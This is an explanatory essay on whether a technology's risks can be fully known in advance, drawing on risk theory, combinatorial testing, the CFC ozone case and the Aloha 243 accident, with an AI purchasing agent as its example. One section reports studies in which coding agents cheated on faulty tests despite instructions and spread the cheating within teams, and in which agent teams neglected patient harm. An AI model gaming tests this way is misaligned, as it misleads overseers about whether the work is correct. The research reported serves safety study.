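# Whether a Technology's Risks Can Be Fully Known in Advance

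## What it would mean to know a technology's risks in advance

Risk analysts, philosophers of technology and regulators have long asked how much anyone can know about a technology's dangers before people use it. Engineers and their critics argued over this in the 1970s, when a large American study of nuclear reactor accidents appeared. The question arose again with genetically modified crops and now with artificial intelligence (AI). Some argue that a complex technology can cause harm in more situations than anyone can list or test beforehand. On this view, it is unreasonable both to insist that its makers first prevent every harm, which nobody can guarantee, and to adopt it as though its risks were known. The Collingridge dilemma, which often comes up in the same discussions, is a different problem. It is the observation that a technology is easy to change while its harms are unknown and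 hard to change once they have appeared.

Whether the argument works depends a good deal on what "knowing the risks" means, and the phrase has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

### A hospital's purchasing agent

A hospital might hand its purchasing to an AI agent, a program that runs on a general-purpose language model and can plan and act over many steps without a person directing each one. The agent would track stock, order drugs, gloves and spare parts, and negotiate prices and delivery dates with suppliers' AI agents. Before switching it on, the hospital's owner wants to be able to say she knows its risks. What would she have to know?

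According to *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024), an assessor would have to identify the errors, malfunctions, misuses and other unwanted consequences that could follow from using a system, and if possible give each a probability. She would also need a fairly precise idea of who and what is exposed to them. For a system that orders hospital supplies, that includes the patients, the budget, and perhaps a second hospital that draws on the same warehouse. Finally, she would have to judge how vulnerable each of these is. A missed delivery is a nuisance on a ward with two weeks' stock but an emergency in a dialysis unit with one day's stock.

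Zanotti and colleagues think that an owner can do this for some systems, such as rule-based programs in controlled settings. An older purchasing program that reorders gloves whenever stock drops below 400 boxes would probably qualify. They are much more doubtful about general-purpose systems, because people can use them for tasks that nobody designed or trained them for, and every new use can go wrong in its own ways.

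### Scenario, hazard and residual risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from engineering. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. An answer to the first question is a scenario, a specific course of events that involves a system, its users and its surroundings and that may end in harm. In one scenario for the hospital, a supplier runs out of the usual strength of heparin, a blood thinner. The supplier's agent offers vials of ten times the concentration at a good price, the hospital's agent accepts because the product name matches, and a nurse on a night shift draws up the usual volume.

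Kaplan and Garrick then wrote the risk as a set of triplets,

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N,

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. They objected to the common habit of multiplying probability by damage to get a single figure. Do that, and a weekly delivery of wrong-sized gloves may come out equal to one fatal overdose in ten years, which no hospital would regard as the same thing.

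A hazard is a source of danger, whether or not it ever causes harm. In Kaplan and Garrick's illustration, the ocean is the hazard. A person who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, and a passenger on the liner Queen Elizabeth runs a small one. The hospital agent's authority to place binding orders for drugs is also a hazard. The owner can add safeguards, such as a spending cap, a pharmacist's approval for anything injectable and a ten-day reserve of essential supplies. The risk that remains after all her chosen precautions is the residual risk, which would include a shortage lasting more than ten days. Kaplan and Garrick held that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never, in principle, zero. Safeguards also create new risk scenarios, since waiting for the pharmacist's approval will sooner or later delay an urgent order.

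### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The owner often cannot fill in all three columns for every row, although the notation makes it look possible, and the reasons differ. The economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the classic distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserving "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. The difference depends on whether one can group the case with enough others like it. People can calculate the odds for a fair die and use statistics to find the odds of a house fire. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because his situation is too unlike any other. He will still form an estimate, and probably a second estimate of how far to trust the first, but Knight thought it badly misleading to call this a probability in the sense that applies to dice and fires.

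In this narrow sense, a situation involves risk when one knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities well enough to calculate with them. The owner knows at least one such probability. Suppose ten years of records show that three in every hundred saline deliveries arrive late. She can then work out how much saline to keep in reserve, as long as the agent keeps buying from much the same suppliers in much the same way.

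Under uncertainty, as later writers define it, one can name the possible outcomes but has no good grounds for assigning them probabilities. The owner can easily imagine a supplier's agent reporting stock that the supplier does not have, but she has no records of how often this happens, because the agents on both sides are a few months old and change with every software update. Zanotti and colleagues give the example of people tricking code-writing models into producing malicious software, which anyone could have foreseen, though it is unclear how anyone could have assigned it a probability before the models were in wide use.

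Ignorance means that nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes. Knight touched on it briefly when he mentioned events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement. Two scholars of science policy later made it a separate category, Wynne in *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (1992) and Stirling in *Keep it complex* (2010), which describes it as the state in which "we don't know what we don't know". Stirling's further category of "ambiguity" covers disputes over what to count, such as whether a cheaper dressing that takes nurses longer to apply does any harm. Wynne's "indeterminacy" includes the mistake of applying a finding beyond the conditions that produced it, as the owner would if she took a summer trial on two wards as a guide to the whole hospital in January.

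Ignorance is awkward to illustrate, because naming the outcome takes it out of the category. One way around this is to tell the reader something that the person in the example doesn't know, as in a story of Kaplan and Garrick's. Some people in Los Angeles put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would say that reaching inside isn't risky, while anyone who knows about the snake would say it is. Similarly, suppose that the suppliers' agents all treat early orders as a sign of a coming shortage, and that the hospital's agent, which has data on price rises before public holidays, starts to order early. The suppliers' agents respond by rationing every hospital in the region at once. This is now a case of uncertainty for the reader, but it is still ignorance for the owner, who has never thought of it and so has no row for it in the table. She may think of it next year, but a risk analysis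 has to rest on the knowledge available when analysts carry it out, as Derbyshire (2026) points out in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*.

Experts can find it hard to take "unknown unknowns" seriously. *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* (Wynne, 2019) reproduces an exchange from a public meeting in London in 2001. A speaker from a British government commission on biotechnology asked the chair of the committee that advised on releasing genetically modified organisms whether it was reasonable for people to worry about unknown unknowns. "Which unknowns?" the chair replied. The speaker answered that the point was that nobody could specify them in advance. The chair still declined to add a warning to the committee's advice to ministers, saying that scientists have to be specific. Wynne presents this as a failure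 to understand ignorance, and it does look like one. But the chair was partly right, because a warning that applies equally to every new product does not help a minister choose among them.

Some theorists reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Kaplan and Garrick defined probability as a measure of someone's state of knowledge and used a lottery to set the scale. A person who is as confident of an event as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower out of a thousand gives that event a probability of 0.632. On this view, which Bayesian statisticians generally share, the owner can always put a number on the supplier with the imaginary stock, and a shortage of data is the reason to use probability. *Towards inclusive social appraisal*, a paper on the governance of synthetic biology, sets out other theorists' reply that a situation can always arise in which nobody has firm grounds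 for confidence in any particular figures.

The two camps agree that the owner can come up with a number but disagree about how much weight it deserves. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, one of the most mature fields of quantitative risk comparison. Many of the studies gave tiny error ranges or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude and together could support almost any ranking of the technologies. This does not refute Kaplan and Garrick, who claimed only that rational people with identical evidence must reach the same figures. It does suggest that experts seldom start from identical evidence and assumptions, and there is much less evidence about a purchasing agent a few months old than about a power station. The word "uncertainty" is useful for cases where the number would depend mostly on whom the owner asked.

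### Three ways to exhaust a risk

To exhaust a risk is to know it completely in advance. That could mean listing every harmful scenario, or setting a trustworthy limit on the total chance of harm without listing the scenarios, such as one serious injury per hundred thousand orders, however the injury happens. Removing all harm, which people sometimes treat as the same thing, is a different achievement because it changes the world as well as what anyone knows about it.

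Fire insurers can bound their losses even though none has a list of all the ways a fire can start. Knight observed that no one can say whether a particular building will burn. An insurer that covers enough buildings can nevertheless predict its total losses well enough to treat them as a fixed cost. Champagne makers do the same with bottles that burst, because the share they lose is nearly constant from year to year. The insurer's bound requires many similar buildings, and Knight stressed that any strong confidence that past proportions will continue also depends on a judgement that the unmeasured factors vary at random.

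The reverse case is an urn that contains red and black balls in unknown numbers. The list of outcomes is complete, but it gives no useful limit on the chance of drawing red. Complete lists of this kind are easy to write. The owner could write down that an order may arrive on time, late, wrong or not at all, which would cover every outcome without telling her how often each will happen. Even perfect knowledge of a risk does not remove it by itself. A gambler who knows every face of a fair die and the exact odds can still lose money betting on it.

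Governments can also remove a hazard without listing every way it might injure someone. *AI-Related Risk* (2024) cites the bans on asbestos in several countries as an example. The hospital's owner can do the same by never switching the agent on, which sets a ceiling of zero on harm from the agent. She still faces the risks of whatever does the ordering instead, such as a clerk misreading a label.

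If an engineer tells the owner that nobody can test every situation and an insurer quotes her a premium for the agent, they don't contradict each other, because they have different kinds of knowledge in mind.

### The argument step by step

The argument opposes two policies. Total prevention means allowing a technology only if no harm can come from it. Full acceptance means adopting a technology without prior limits, either because people think they know its risks or because they mean to repair harms as they appear. Total prevention is stricter than precaution in the usual sense. *The Idea of Precaution*, a paper on regulating new biotechnologies, examines a duty to prevent possible damage or keep it within a permissible degree, but under total prevention no degree of damage is permissible.

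Set out in full, the argument has six steps, and each needs something that the bare statement of it does not supply.

1. Nobody can list or test in advance all the scenarios in which a complex technology may cause harm. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the American report on nuclear accidents of 1975, made essentially this complaint, and Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, still ranked incompleteness above every other criticism of quantitative risk analysis. But Garrick also thought that analysts know how to do more complete assessments and leave them undone because regulations do not require them. The step needs a reason why more effort would not close the gap.

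2. Some of the missing scenarios are serious. A list can be short and still cover a great deal, since an entry such as "pipe break", in Kaplan and Garrick's example, stands for breaks of every kind and size. What this step needs is scenarios that fall outside all the entries, or that do far more damage than the entry would lead anyone to expect.

3. Without a complete list, nobody can set a trustworthy ceiling on the total chance of harm. The fire insurer does just that for houses, so there has to be some relevant difference between houses and the technology in question. Perhaps there are too few similar cases, or they change too quickly for last year's record to be a guide.

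4. Anyone who claims to know the technology's risks in advance therefore overrates what they know, a fault that goes by the name of epistemic arrogance. For this to bite, somebody must actually be making the claim, and there must be a standard for how much confidence a given body of evidence supports. An owner who says only that she expects fewer mistakes than the clerks made has not claimed to know the risks.

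5. Total prevention and full acceptance both depend on such a claim. The thought is that a person who demands proof of harmlessness supposes that such proof is possible, and that a person who accepts the technology outright supposes that the relevant knowledge already exists. The step needs these suppositions to be unavoidable. Someone might demand proof precisely because she expects that nobody can supply it, and someone who plans to repair harms as they appear need not claim to foresee them, only that they will be repairable.

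6. Neither total prevention nor full acceptance is justified. This follows only if nothing else supports either policy, such as the sheer size of the worst case on the side of a ban, or the cost to patients of waiting on the side of adoption. There must also be some other course that does not depend on the same claim to knowledge. For the hospital it might be to let the agent buy gloves and bandages for six months while a pharmacist goes on ordering the heparin.

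## Why the possible interactions of a complex AI system are too many to test

Parts of a system that work well alone can fail in combination, and the number of combinations grows much faster than anyone's capacity to test them. This is the usual reason for doubting Garrick's view that analysts leave their lists of scenarios short only because no regulation makes them continue. If he were right, stricter rules and more money would fix the problem.

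Some faults appear only when inputs are combined. *Man and Machine* (Ahuja, 2013) retells an old story about MYCIN, an early program for medical diagnosis. The computer scientist John McCarthy told the program that a patient was male, then that the patient had undergone amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around a fetus. MYCIN accepted both entries. Each is valid on its own, so a tester who tried them separately would have found no fault.

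### Counting the combinations

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent depends on 40 things, each of which can be in one of two states. For example, a supplier's website is up or down, the month's spending is over or under the cap, and the pharmacist is on duty or at home. With n such parts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each part can pair with n − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. There are 2ⁿ combinations of states, because each added part doubles the number. The last column below gives the time needed to test all these combinations at 1,000 a second.

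| Parts | Pairs | Combinations | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 190 | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 435 | about 1.1 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | 780 | about 1.1 trillion | 35 years |
| 50 | 1,225 | about 1,100 trillion | 36,000 years |

Faster computers help very little. Equipment that ran a thousand times as many tests a second could fully test a system with only ten more parts in the same 35 years. Two states per part is also a modest assumption. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs that can each have ten values. It has 10²⁰ combinations of settings, which would take over three billion years to test at 1,000 a second.

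The order of events adds many more cases to test, since 20 events can happen in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Order can affect a language model's answers even when it shouldn't. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now several generations old, multiple-choice questions, then shuffled the four answer options. In several cases the model changed its answer on at least half of the shuffled versions.

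Older programs give users a form with a few boxes, but people can type anything to a language model. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word messages. Nearly all are gibberish, but if only one in a billion billion made sense, there would still be 10²² to test. Testing one phrasing of each request doesn't ensure that the others will work as well. In an example from *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in a prompt turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

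A system's surroundings also change. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES*, a project page from the American standards agency, gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to deal with fog, animals, road markings and other vehicles in any combination. Users change too. A tester can write the opening message in advance, but what a user types next depends on the reply. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, found at least one follow-up message in 61.5% of conversations. People reported a failure in 30% of those conversations, compared with 12% of those that ended after a single exchange.

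### How much a clean test record proves

Testers can't run all these tests, but they may not need to. They can try a random sample of situations, just as pollsters interview a sample of voters.

Suppose that each order the purchasing agent places has the same small chance p of containing a dangerous mistake, independently of the others. The chance of N orders in a row without one is then (1 − p)ᴺ. If p were large enough to make a clean run of N orders less than 5% likely, and the tester gets a clean run anyway, she can conclude with 95% confidence that p is smaller than that. The borderline value is the one for which

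(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/N.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean orders, the owner can say with 95% confidence that the agent makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one order in 1,000. At 200 orders a day, that limit still allows about one dangerous mistake every five days. She would need three million clean orders, or about 41 years of the hospital's orders, to lower the limit to one in a million.

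The rule is valuable because it covers every mistake a tester would recognise, including kinds nobody listed. But the test orders have to resemble the real ones, in the same proportions. The agent also has to stay the same, so strictly, an update to the language model resets N to zero.

For some systems, the required N is too large to be practical. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs for tasks such as controlling an aircraft, where the requirement may be a failure chance of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. If failures come at a constant rate, a system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once cuts the average wait for the first failure to a million hours, or 114 years. One failure is too few for a good estimate,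 and by the rule of three, the copies would have to run three times as long without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways around the problem. One is to keep repairing the program and extrapolate from its improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would bring the program to the required standard, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

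The other way is to have three separate teams each write a version of the program, then use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, then two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But people who solve the same problem tend to make mistakes in the same places. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A hospital that has three AI models check every order should expect similar shared failures, especially if the models were trained on much the same text.

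Systems that receive inputs slowly need much less testing time. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, a program that receives one input a day would need only 1.32 years of testing to meet the same standard. Simulated orders for the purchasing agent also go through faster than real ones, but the simulation relies on a guess about how the suppliers' agents behave.

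A public chatbot has almost the opposite problem from an aircraft. If it answers a billion queries a day and gives a dangerous answer to one in a million, it gives a thousand dangerous answers a day. Yet a rate of one in a million is easy to test for by aviation standards, because the test takes three million queries with no dangerous answers, and the service handles that many in a little over four minutes. But a person reading one answer a minute, day and night, would need nearly six years to check those answers for danger.

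To show that she should expect fewer than one dangerous answer in ten years, the operator would need thirty years' worth of queries with no dangerous answers. With this method, vouching for any system over a given period of use takes three times that much testing without a failure. Researchers have tried to improve on this by forecasting rare failures from more common ones and by writing formal proofs about programs.

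### Agents in groups

A test can also cover too little of the system. Testing an AI purchasing agent alone, for example, leaves out the suppliers' agents it deals with. If twelve suppliers each use one of five language models, there are already about 244 million possible assignments of models to suppliers.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) distinguishes several ways these agents can affect one another. One agent may simply pass on information or a task. Two agents may communicate, for instance to haggle over a price. Agents may also coordinate through their surroundings without exchanging messages, as drivers do at a traffic light. For example, the hospital's agent might see a warehouse's stock figure fall and buy early, which lowers the figure that the next hospital's agent sees. If each purchase encourages another, the buying keeps growing, but it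 may settle down if falling stocks also push up the price and put buyers off. The study used imagined scenarios, such as trading agents in an electricity market that follow one another or tacitly collude, so it can't show how often such things happen.

Two studies from November 2026 compare agents alone with agents in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied cheating by coding agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test contained a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told the agents not to use tricks to pass the tests, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it used a forbidden trick to pass the faulty test. The study included 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, most of which ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

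Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed teammates' submitted code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the file held only honest work. Rejecting the cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

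Some of this cheating did not depend on the group. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, so single-agent tests that included it would have caught the problem. The results also varied widely by model and task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

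*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, targets the researchers had chosen so that no program could meet both. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. But on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. An operator could not have predicted how a team would behave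 from tests of one agent, or even from the same team's results on the other task.

Teams that missed more sepsis also saved money, because the two goals conflict. The transcripts suggest this was neglect more than choice, though someone might defend such a choice. The coders tended to stick to their own modules and leave the finished program to somebody else. In a statistical analysis, whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm to patients and tried to fix it accounted for about 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The link was weaker on the news task. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, but making one coder responsible for safety and having the manager write a safety specification did help on the sepsis task.

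This is good evidence against relying on tests of single agents, but weaker evidence that groups are untestable, because the researchers did test groups and found some remedies. The hospital's owner is in a worse position than the researchers because she can't test the suppliers' agents herself, and any of the twelve may be different next week.

### Whether most combinations matter

Vaid's largest effect came from only one addition to the ordinary set-up, an accepted cheat in a file. If most failures also come from a single addition, the trillion combinations hardly matter.

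Kuhn and colleagues studied records of real software failures and counted how many conditions had to coincide to cause each one. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two. In the 109 medical device recalls with usable details, testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions were enough to cause more than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) surveys the evidence and reports that up to three conditions are enough to cause about 90% of failures.

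Far fewer tests are needed because each one covers many combinations at once. In the device with 20 inputs, there are 4,845 ways to pick four inputs and 10,000 ways to set each four, which makes 48,450,000 four-way combinations. Each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 4,845 of these combinations. Kuhn and colleagues estimated that about 20,000 well-chosen tests would cover them all, compared with 10²⁰ tests for every possible setting of the device. For the purchasing agent's 40 two-state parts, nine tests are enough to cover all four settings of every pair. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this kind of testing "effectively exhaustive" but acknowledges that it isn't guaranteed to find every defect.

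For a good deal of ordinary software, this is a sufficient answer to the counting argument.

But Kuhn and colleagues attached two conditions to it. The inputs should take only a few distinct values, and the program's behaviour should not depend on complicated sequences of events. An agent that reads free text and negotiates for days meets neither condition. When an input has too many values, testers usually group the values they expect the program to treat alike, and anyone would have put "Answers" and "ANSWERS" in the same group.

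Reported failures may also be a biased sample, since a failure that needs eight conditions is rare and hard to diagnose. But Kuhn and colleagues found that failures in products already on sale were no harder to trigger than those in systems still under development, which is some evidence against such a bias.

It is less clear whether the pattern holds for language models. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, describes it as an assumption of the method. *ProxySPEX* (2025), by Landon Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, provides some direct evidence for it. They hid different sets of words from a model and recorded how its output changed. Some of the texts were film reviews of 256 to 512 words, which allow at least 2²⁵⁶ different sets. Yet for a given review, a formula with about 200 terms, each for a word or a group of words acting together, approximated the model's output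 about as well as a much longer formula did. The models in these experiments were small.

Qin and colleagues got a similar result with multiple-choice questions. A small fraction of the possible interactions between words accounted for nearly all of a model's score on a given question. They also reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. When the model's answer changed, about half of the important interactions reversed their effect, and fewer than 7% stayed much the same. Most of the interactions shifted even when the answer did not change.

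So a language model's output may depend on only a few factors at a time, but which ones may change with the wording. That is a serious problem for a method that starts from a fixed list of factors. Neither study shows how many factors it takes to cause a harmful failure, because both measured what changes an output, whether or not it is harmful.

Trying each combination once may not be enough. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that many faults in traditional software appear whenever their conditions occur, whereas a trained model's behaviour depends on how often a combination came up in its training data. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a test and then fail it on the next attempt. A single test of one of Vaid's lone agents would have shown no cheating 93 times out of 100. To show that the failure rate is below 1% in each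 of 20,000 situations, the rule of three requires 300 clean runs of each, or six million tests. That is expensive but feasible, provided that the tester has chosen the right factors to combine, but she can't include a factor that nobody has thought of.

### Analysing the program instead of testing it

Some writers think the theory of computation rules out predicting what a program will do by reading it instead of testing it.

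In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs the number 7. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 500 lines.

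*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of reasoning to harm. Suppose a procedure could examine any program and its input and always report correctly whether running it would harm people. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that runs T on I in a way that can't hurt anyone, then does something harmful once T has stopped. The new program does harm if and only if T stops, so the procedure could be used to determine whether any program stops on any input. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so the supposed procedure can't exist.

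The proof is sound, but it is about a procedure that has to work for every program, and the hospital wants to know about one. Many programs are easy to analyse. Anyone can read the few lines of the old glove-ordering program and see that it will never order heparin. A checking procedure can also return "don't know" for programs it can't analyse, and the hospital can refuse to run those. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, though the hospital will reject some harmless programs.

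These theorems also don't strictly apply to a real computer, which has a finite memory. In principle, one could run such a machine without outside input until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat itself for ever. This is impractical because a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. The obstacle is again the number of cases, which an analyst can sometimes get around by proving something about a whole class of them at once. But to prove that the purchasing agent will never harm a patient, she would first have to define harm mathematically and specify what the nurses, the couriers and the twelve suppliers' agents might do.

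## Harms that nobody has thought of

In 35 years, a tester could try all trillion combinations of the 40 things she knows the hospital's purchasing agent depends on. But if the agent did harm because of a forty-first thing, or in a way that looked harmless at the time, she would record a pass. More testing time would not help, because she would not know what else to test for.

### What people leave off a list

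Many lists of hazards end with a line for "other", which in principle covers everything the list leaves out. A 1978 experiment showed that people use that line badly. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how college students were shown a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that fails to start. It had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh branch covered all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 trips delayed by a starting failure were due to each branch.

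Two more groups of students got a tree with three of the six branches missing. If they had noticed the gap, they would have given "other" as much as the first group gave to "other" and the missing branches combined. The researchers then repeated the test with car mechanics who had an average of about 15 years' experience.

| Group and missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the short tree, if people had adjusted fully | "Other" on the short tree, actual |
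|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

In the first row, "other" should have gained 39 percentage points but gained only about six. The students gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a short tree also thought cars failed to start less often overall.

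Slovic and colleagues judged the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, which seems a little harsh. On the same short tree, the mechanics adjusted their estimates by about 40% of the amount they should have, and the students by 16%, though only 29 mechanics took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, also found that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still did not adjust fully.

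*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) lists three possible explanations. The students may have trusted whoever drew the diagram to include the main causes, they may have found it hard to think of causes that weren't shown, or they may have been unsure which branch a cause belonged to. The instructions warned everyone that the main branches probably didn't cover every possibility, which is evidence against the first explanation.

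Most drivers have heard of a faulty starter, so the experiment is about things that people know but fail to think of at the time. It can't show how much allowance to make for things that nobody knows. The students had the easier task, though, because one who stopped to ask what was missing could have remembered the answer.

### A refrigerant chosen for its safety

In the 1920s, household refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, who worked for General Motors, and two colleagues looked for a gas that would not burn or poison people. They chose dichlorodifluoromethane, one of the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. In 1930 Midgley inhaled the gas in front of the American Chemical Society and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither toxic nor flammable.

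Manufacturers later also used CFCs in spray cans, foams and solvents. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found traces of one CFC in the air over the Atlantic. He wrote that such compounds posed "no conceivable hazard", and at the time nobody had thought of one.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where the gas was going. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and rain does not wash them out. Over many years they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off a chlorine atom. The atom then reacts with ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of that light:

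Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can react with ozone again. One atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a less reactive compound.

No amount of testing refrigerators would have revealed that CFCs damage the ozone layer. The damage happened many miles above the ground, and it resulted from the same stability that made the gas safe indoors. Chemists in 1928 also lacked much of the science they would have needed to predict it. Sydney Chapman did not publish the first theory of how sunlight makes and destroys ozone until 1930.

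Ozone loss was a widely recognized risk after 1974, but scientists still failed to predict the most severe loss. Their models showed a slow decline over many decades. In 1985, three researchers from the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the polar winter, which convert harmless chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone when the sun returns.

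Someone who knew nothing about chlorine chemistry could have become suspicious of CFCs as early as 1950, because a gas that nothing breaks down has to collect somewhere. Regulators now routinely ask how long a new chemical persists. But asking that in 1950 would not have been enough to identify the harm, and a company that gave up CFCs on a suspicion might have gone back to gases it knew were deadly.

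### When the engineering is wrong

Engineers can also have a thorough theory of a danger, test it carefully and still be wrong. On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 of Aloha Airlines was flying between two Hawaiian islands with 95 people aboard when an 18-foot length of the upper cabin tore away at 24,000 feet. The air swept a flight attendant out to her death. The pilots managed to land the damaged plane.

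Boeing had planned for a torn fuselage. The sociologist Downer (2010) explains in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that the designers divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels with straps along the edges. When a crack reached a strap, it was supposed to turn, so that the panel would flap open and let the air out safely. They allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Since they expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade, they tested the design by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the planned life of the aircraft, and found no major cracks. The aircraft in Hawaii still failed after 89,680 flights.

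The test fuselage was new, properly glued and kept in a dry laboratory, whereas the aircraft in Hawaii was 19 years old and flew in warm, salty air. The glue between its overlapping metal sheets had not held, and salt water got into the gaps. The rivets then had to carry loads that the designers had meant for the glue, and small cracks grew from one rivet hole after another along a row. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed that none could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections. They had not foreseen that many short cracks in a line could suddenly join up.

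Downer calls this an epistemic accident, an accident caused by a technical belief that turns out to be false although people had good reasons to hold it. He considers such accidents unavoidable because engineers always have to build on theories that may be wrong and tests that leave things out.

The NTSB, the American transport safety board, took a different view. Its report, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, gives the probable cause as the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect the damage. The NTSB also believed that the airline had enough information about the joints to have found and repaired it. The history in *Boeing 737-200*, an account by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, supports this. Airlines began reporting corrosion in the joints in 1970, and Boeing stopped using the glued design in 1972. By 1987 there were reports of fatigue cracks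 at several joints, including the right-hand counterpart of the one that later failed, but the FAA ordered inspections at only two others. One passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded flight 243 but did not tell the crew.

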